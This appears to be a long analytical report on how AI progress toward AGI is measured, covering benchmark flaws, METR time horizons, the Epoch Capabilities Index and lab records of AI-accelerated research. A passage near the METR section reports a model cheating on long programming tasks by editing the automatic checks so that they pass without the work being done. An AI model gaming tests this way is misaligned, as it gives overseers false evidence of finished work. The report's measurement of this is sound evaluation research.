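Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If they are right, a model's lowest scores are a better guide to how close it is to AGI than its total score. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects for a similar reason to weighting all abilities equally. A model that gets 90% in speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a model is generally intelligent.

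After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form new lasting memories, yet he still scored above average on an IQ test. Most people would say that he remained intelligent, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. One severe deficit can thus rule out most jobs even when a person does well on IQ tests. The argument from the weakest ability is therefore stronger if AGI means doing most economically valuable work than if it means reasoning well.

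Tools weaken the argument further. Molaison could have done more with a reliable assistant who wrote everything down, and a model can keep its own notes. If the notes work well enough for months of real work, the missing ability matters less, regardless of the model's test profile. Finding out would require long workplace trials rather than a short memory test.

A low score is also a poor guide to how long an improvement will take. GPT-4 scored zero for both reasoning and auditory processing, while GPT-5 scored seven points and six points respectively. GPT-4's zero for auditory processing meant only that it had no way to take in sound, which engineers knew how to add. The zero for memory storage has lasted longer, and raising it may need a new method. The profile doesn't distinguish between these two cases, so someone has to judge separately how hard each gap is to close.

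Critics can also say that the weights are arbitrary, which Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede. The same GPT-5 results would total 63% if memory storage were left out and the other nine abilities were weighted equally, but 44% if memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine shared the rest. The framework also lets people grade the tasks by hand, so two careful graders may reach different totals.

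Averages that penalise weak abilities have a similar problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* breaks GPT-5's working memory into four parts, with scores of 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100, and gives their geometric mean as 1.9. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so the calculation must have replaced the zero with a tiny number. About 0.0001 fits the published result. Replacing it with 1, still a very low score, would give a mean of 18.8.

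Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores beside the total. That seems right, because a zero in an essential ability can show that a system isn't yet AGI under their definition, and we can't estimate how many years away AGI is from the total, however the abilities are weighted.

### When the tests fail

Indexes and profiles are only as good as the tests behind them, and three prominent benchmarks ran into trouble in 2026.

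SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems. A model repairs a program, and automated tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

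These two faults make each other worse. A model that writes its own correct repair may fail a faulty test, while one that has memorized the original programmer's repair will pass. At the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better recall of old answers instead of better programming. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Until then, many people had treated a gain of one or two points as news, and Epoch AI had included the benchmark in its own analysis of the common component.

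FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

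The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The early score may therefore have been too low. But even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors and the best model of 2025 had solved every faulty problem without getting credit, its true score would still have been under 50%. Most of the improvement is real, although it concerns problems whose answers a computer can check.

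A score near zero when a benchmark launches is only weak evidence that AGI is far away. Benchmark designers choose tasks that current models fail, since an easy test would be out of date immediately. Epoch AI also suspects that tests get more attention when leading models do badly on them. Within 14 months of the 5% score in July 2025, it was clear that AI had not been decades away from advanced mathematics.

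Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026 as a set of small games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal themselves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the skills it tests as handling novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting. People can solve all the games. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the leading models at launch, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and on 3 September ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

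The two Astra scores came from different harnesses. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for every company's models and treats the 62.7% from that harness as the score to compare with earlier ones. Its Provider Adapter harness allows OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model can draw on at any moment. These features removed nearly all the remaining failures. A long game produces more material than a model can easily keep track of, so the harness may have compensated for the lack of long-term memory that the profiles show. The Next Web objected in a headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

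Which score matters depends on the definition of AGI. The higher score is more relevant to the economic definition, because a company that wants work done will use the model with its best software. Under Chollet's definition, it matters how much of the success came from engineers who knew what such a task requires. If the software's features help equally with other kinds of unfamiliar work, they are a general improvement and should count. If they help mostly with turn-based games, 62.7% is the more accurate score. Running both harnesses on several new kinds of task would show which is the case.

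Even the lower score is better evidence of progress towards general ability than another mathematics record. The games were designed to be unfamiliar, people can solve them without special training, and a system near AGI would have to do the same. But developers had six months to work on this type of game and were openly interested in it. We might have put the probability of a rise this large at 80% if AGI were within ten years and 40% if it were further off, which would give a likelihood ratio of two.

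OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. That caution makes sense because the games isolate abstract reasoning and leave out most of what people need for their work. Reasoning counts for 10% of the total on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 already had seven of those ten points, so full marks in reasoning would have raised its total from 57% to 60%.

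## Trend lines in capability: how they are fitted and how far they can be extended

A benchmark that goes from near zero to saturation in about a year, as FrontierMath's hardest tier did, provides only a few data points for a trend line. Tracking progress for longer requires a scale with no upper limit. The best-known is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's graph of time horizons against release dates has become the basis for one of the most popular arguments that AGI is near, because the line is steep and anyone can extend it to the date when a model could do work that takes a person a month or a year.

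### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to do each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks that range from about a second to more than 20 hours.

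Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. Software scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and staff review suspicious passes for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. How quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer depends on β. On a logarithmic scale of task length, where one hour to two is the same distance as ten to twenty, this is the same S-shaped logistic curve that Epoch AI uses for its index. The software picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving each task less weight if the suite contains many similar ones.

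The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Two models with the same headline number, h, can differ a good deal in reliability. Suppose a model has an h of two hours and a β of 1. Its 80% horizon is then 30 minutes, and it should succeed at 20% of eight-hour tasks. If β is 0.5 instead, the 80% horizon drops to seven and a half minutes, but the success rate on eight-hour tasks rises to 33%.

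A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. When models succeed, they typically finish several times faster.

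### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
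| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from the table that METR (2026) published in January, when it enlarged its task suite. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The software had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too long. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The value for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.

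From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every 196 days. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated it at about four months. The choice of tasks affects these numbers nearly as much as the choice of period. METR's previous task suite gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

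Part of the speed-up may come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models with a more flexible curve. Between about two and 30 minutes, the length of a task hardly affected how hard it was for AI, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour about nine months later. Most of the rise in the first year of the "since 2024" trend was therefore in the easier range, below 30 minutes.

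The table allows a rough check. The horizon doubled about every 80 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. Including Opus 4.6 lowers the second figure to about 97 days, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide for this to be strong evidence. A doubling time of three to four months looks reasonable for the recent past, and 89 days is towards the fast end.

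### From 16 hours to a month or a year

Extending the line takes one formula:

days needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. A month-long task is therefore about 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and a year-long task is about seven.

| Doubling time | To a 167-hour month | To a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 300 days | about 620 days |
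| 122 days (four months) | about 410 days | about 850 days |
| 196 days | about 660 days | about 1,370 days |

Counting from March 2026, models would reach a month-long horizon between January 2027 and January 2028, and a year-long one between late 2027 and late 2029. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours instead of 16, every date would come three to seven months (one doubling) earlier. An error in the doubling time matters more, because the resulting error in the dates grows with every doubling.

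Neither endpoint is AGI, because METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other domains, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, where the trends were also exponential but at different levels. If the horizon in some other kind of work is a hundred times shorter, it is about ten minutes when the software horizon is 16 hours, which puts it about 6.6 doublings behind. That work would reach 16 hours more than a year and a half later at 89 days per doubling, or more than three and a half years later at 196 days.

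The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with complete instructions and an automatic check. METR compares the model with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than with an employee who knows it well. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running tests on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete only 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such records to argue that both METR's trend line and forecasts like AI 2027 greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

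A model with a 50% time horizon of one year would still fail half its attempts at year-long projects, which few employers would accept. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio held, models would reach 80% success at month-long tasks three or four doublings after they reached 50%. METR thinks its 80% values are probably too low, so the real delay may be shorter.

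AGI might not need a year-long time horizon. Very few jobs consist of one indivisible year-long task, and a manager can split most projects into pieces of a few days each. For this reason, METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A system that could reliably do any three-day piece of any office job, and reliably notice when a piece had gone wrong, might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter with a horizon of 24 working hours. Using the trend line to date AGI therefore requires choosing a task length, a success rate and a range of work, none of which can be derived from the line itself.

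### Where the measurements give out

METR warns on its graph that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Its task suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and only 31 that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Weeks after releasing the enlarged suite, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its February progress report. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

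With so few long tasks, the fitted horizon of a strong model depends on details that seem irrelevant. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% further out, where there is little data to correct it. Removing the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to just over 7 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of these tasks.

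The human times are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. When task lengths are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but the method involves much guesswork. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, allowed for uncertain human times in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task is twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles and the slope stays the same.

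That argument holds only if the error is the same along the whole scale. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and bend the trend line. Testing this possibility requires data that METR hasn't released.

A newer difficulty is that a model may cheat on a long programming task by passing the automatic check without doing the work, for example by editing the check. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the 50% horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gives a low value, since the model might have solved the tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR did not regard any of the figures as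 robust. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table.

METR published a larger replacement task suite in November. The report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The new suite has more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

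Those two results are some of the best evidence on whether the trend line holds for work that a computer can't check. They suggest that models' judgment is well behind their coding, but each is a single measurement, so they don't show how fast judgment is improving. The November result will have marked the start of a trend if models produce useful evaluation designs a year from now, but it will have been evidence of a more lasting gap if they still produce none.

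### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader than the time horizon, which covers one family of tasks. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the top score on the index grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The change coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration around that time when it compared four measures of capability. It cautions that programming and mathematics suit the training behind reasoning models, so progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

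Since then the rate for released models has been roughly steady. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year. The top score rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (167, September 2026). The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes that OpenAI measured 16.4 points a year since August 2025 with its own version of the index. These differences are small enough that the choice of start date and benchmarks could explain them.

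The trend looks different for unreleased models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that scores on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that public models alone might show only a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation.

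Mixing public and internal models on one graph can exaggerate an acceleration. For example, a company could improve steadily by 15 points a year and release each model three months after finishing it. If the graph used release dates for the early models and the date training ended for the last one, the final year would show 18.75 points of progress, making the rate look 1.25 times as fast as it was. This effect is too small to explain METR's result, since the low end of its interval is 1.5. But the result covers only one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

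### What drives the lines

A trend is safer to extend if its causes will continue. Researchers usually attribute gains in capability to more computing power for training, better algorithms, and more or better data. The effects of the first two multiply. If a laboratory uses four times as much computing power as last year, and better algorithms make that computing three times as effective, the result is as good as using twelve times the computing power with the old algorithms.

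According to an influential estimate, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that improvement. They trained small models with and without important innovations from the period and found that those innovations together explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature multiplied that by less than ten, so the total was under 100-fold, far below the estimated 22,000.

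Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power used. By extending that result to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. Much of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind described in 2022. Both ideas were public, and a handful of papers seem to have mattered more than hundreds of small improvements.

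Because gains from better algorithms depend on scale, they should also slow if spending on computing slows. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one when a laboratory trains with one unit of computing, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. If the laboratory increases its computing to 1,000 units over several years, the new design becomes 16 times as efficient as the old one. Someone who measured only the largest models would record an eightfold improvement in algorithms over that period, even though nobody had invented anything since the new design. If computing then stopped growing, the improvement would stop too, but a forecaster who treated algorithms and computing as independent would expect it to continue.

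The study ends in 2023, before reasoning models, whose main ingredient was different. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards successful attempts. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the rapid growth in horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% of a fixed computing budget to 50%, the computing used for it grows fiftyfold. That amount can then only double before it takes up the whole budget, and after that it can grow no faster than the budget does.

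Data is the hardest of the three to measure, because laboratories keep it secret. The trend lines for software and mathematics are probably steep partly because practice problems that a computer can check are cheap to make, so we should not expect the same slope where training data is expensive.

METR's work at Anthropic points to a fourth cause, AI that helps with the research. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration there to this help, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If METR is right, the trend lines could steepen even as reinforcement learning reaches its limit. A trend that has been straight for years may therefore have several causes, some weakening and some strengthening, so its past straightness is weaker evidence about the future than it seems.

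The data can't show where a slowdown would begin. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because growth hasn't slowed and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

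### How well earlier extrapolations did

Forecasters can test a method by setting aside the later models, fitting a line to the earlier ones and checking the prediction. David Owen of Epoch AI did this for older language models in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He used the amount of training computing to predict the scores of models trained with about ten times as much as those he had fitted. The typical error was six percentage points for the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a large collection of tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. An average is easier to predict because surprises on single tasks partly cancel out. This only partly helps in forecasting AGI, because a model can reach the predicted average and still lack a particular ability.

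Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). For their actual forecasts, they used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, a score based on which chatbot's answers people prefer, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark results. They expected the best AI agents to score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest scores at the time.

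A forecast that is six points too high after a year is decent, and flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the error. Because of the faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found, a model that hadn't seen the original repairs might have been unable to score much above 84%. The forecasters could not have known that. Like all such methods, theirs assumed that the benchmark would remain a valid measure up to its maximum score.

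METR's trend line can be checked against models released since its publication. In March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of about seven months and added that it might have fallen to four months in 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, a seven-month doubling time implies a horizon of about two and a half hours for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. A four-month doubling time implies nearly five hours and about seven. METR measured a little over five hours and about 12. The four-month rate was closer for both models, even though it rested on a few models from one year and the seven-month rate on six years of data.

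Even careful forecasters who used the trend line have guessed both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found some of the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, and wrote that such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the suite used at the time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. She had started from the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

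Nobody can properly score that forecast now, because the suite she had in mind can't distinguish 24 hours from 40, and a longer suite with different tasks would measure a somewhat different quantity. Extrapolation has held up in tests covering about a year, or a tenfold increase in computing, on scales that still worked at the far end. Extending METR's line from 16 hours to a working year would take it seven doublings past the last reliable measurement.

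## Records from inside the laboratories: how far AI speeds up AI research

The trend lines describe finished models, but the leading laboratories also keep records of how they build those models, including how much of the work they give to AI and how often the AI succeeds. These records matter because AI research automation, the use of AI systems to build better ones, could lead to recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up this research, better models arrive sooner and can then speed it up further.

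In 2026 several laboratories published records of how far AI speeds up their research, and METR examined one company from the inside. The results seem to conflict. Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI. But by one reading of the data from OpenAI and Google, their AI agents are reliable only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes or less.

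### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and required about 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. According to thezvi, the team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff surveys, and figures on how much code people wrote and how much the company spent on running agents. The team also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld data in a few cases.

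METR published its results on 5 November. Anthropic's capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, so about two years of progress at the old pace took one year. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the index's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, there was some disagreement within METR's team.

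The result also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors. A company that is behind can use ideas that others have already tested, so its pace can overstate how fast the whole field is moving. OpenAI's rate on its own version of the index is only about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate for the field, although the figures cover different periods.

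Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

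### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR (2026) explained in July that estimating how much progress is due to AI also requires estimating what human researchers and training compute contributed. Training compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, so it could explain an acceleration only if it had started growing even faster, and METR is confident that it didn't. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but considers that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

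The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that help the pace would have been about 1.18, so the additional use of AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18). If AI accounted for only half of the increase, it would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of it came from AI. Their finding about inputs is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a laboratory also pays for staff, data and computing for experiments. For example, if faster growth in all these inputs alone would have made progress 1.5 times as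 fast (an invented figure), AI would have to account for only a factor of 1.27 (1.9 ÷ 1.5).

The effects of spending and AI are also hard to separate, because running agents costs money. If an economist counts the bill for agents as research spending, a gain that METR credits to AI may look like the result of higher spending. The distinction still matters, because an acceleration that depends on ever faster growth in budgets has to end fairly soon, while help from AI could increase as the models improve.

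METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing material. Much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Infobae reports that METR itself said the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

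Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

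An earlier episode shows why outside access is useful. In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

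METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can't inspect the evidence, so the incentives of those reporting it matter. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear about fast progress. METR gained nothing from the sale, and thezvi says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes wishful thinking by METR less likely, but the data Anthropic supplied could still contain mistakes.

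### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

OpenAI publishes more detail than Anthropic, including how long its agents run. Its research organisation used less than one agent-workday for every human workday until June, 3.1 in mid-August and 5.7 in October. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, including agents that run in parallel and agents that other agents start. An agent that spends all night on a wrong answer adds as much to this total as one that spends all night finding an important bug. The total therefore measures effort, and it doesn't mean that each researcher has three or six extra colleagues.

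OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025. Agents could have caused this by preparing experiments faster, but OpenAI notes that its available computing also grew considerably over the same period. Fewer researchers now ask other teams for technical help, which is better evidence that agents save time. One team has stopped holding its sessions for helping people fix their experiments.

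The success rates are more informative because they measure finished work. OpenAI's November update gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own, which varies greatly with the kind of work. The figures come from OpenAI and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Work given to agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
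| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Monitoring a training run mostly means noticing that something has gone wrong, while writing the software that runs a model involves many choices that have to work together, and an error may appear only much later. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

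Agents have contributed less to deciding what to research. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August was high-level planning. Staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Researchers in safety and post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant) credited people with all the main ideas. Some who work on pre-training, the earlier and larger stage, said they had developed solutions with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

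Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In September, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

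Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so Claude was partly judging its own role. If the 26% means that Claude took over tasks that used to fill 26% of staff time, and those tasks now take no human time, the remaining work would still take 74% of the original time. Research would then be at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A larger speed-up would require Claude to help with tasks that people lead. Consistent with this, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and that fully autonomous contributions are still less important.

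### Sixteen minutes or several hours

Naam bases his case against the benchmark trend lines on records like these. On his reading, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. The Google figure comes from a chart covering only one period, which Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Estimates based on capability index scores would put the 80% time horizon at roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the figures Naam uses.

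Those longer estimates are partly extrapolations. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure, the gaps are about 15-fold and 27-fold. These smaller gaps may be underestimates, because Mythos Preview is older than the models in the OpenAI and Google data.

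Much of the gap may come from whose working time is counted. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam reports that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster. A ten-hour task on METR's scale could then count as one hour if a laboratory estimates how long its own specialist would take. That would shrink the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to 3.3 and 4.1, or seven to eight months of progress at four months per doubling. If experts are only three times as fast, the remaining gap is 14 to 15 months.

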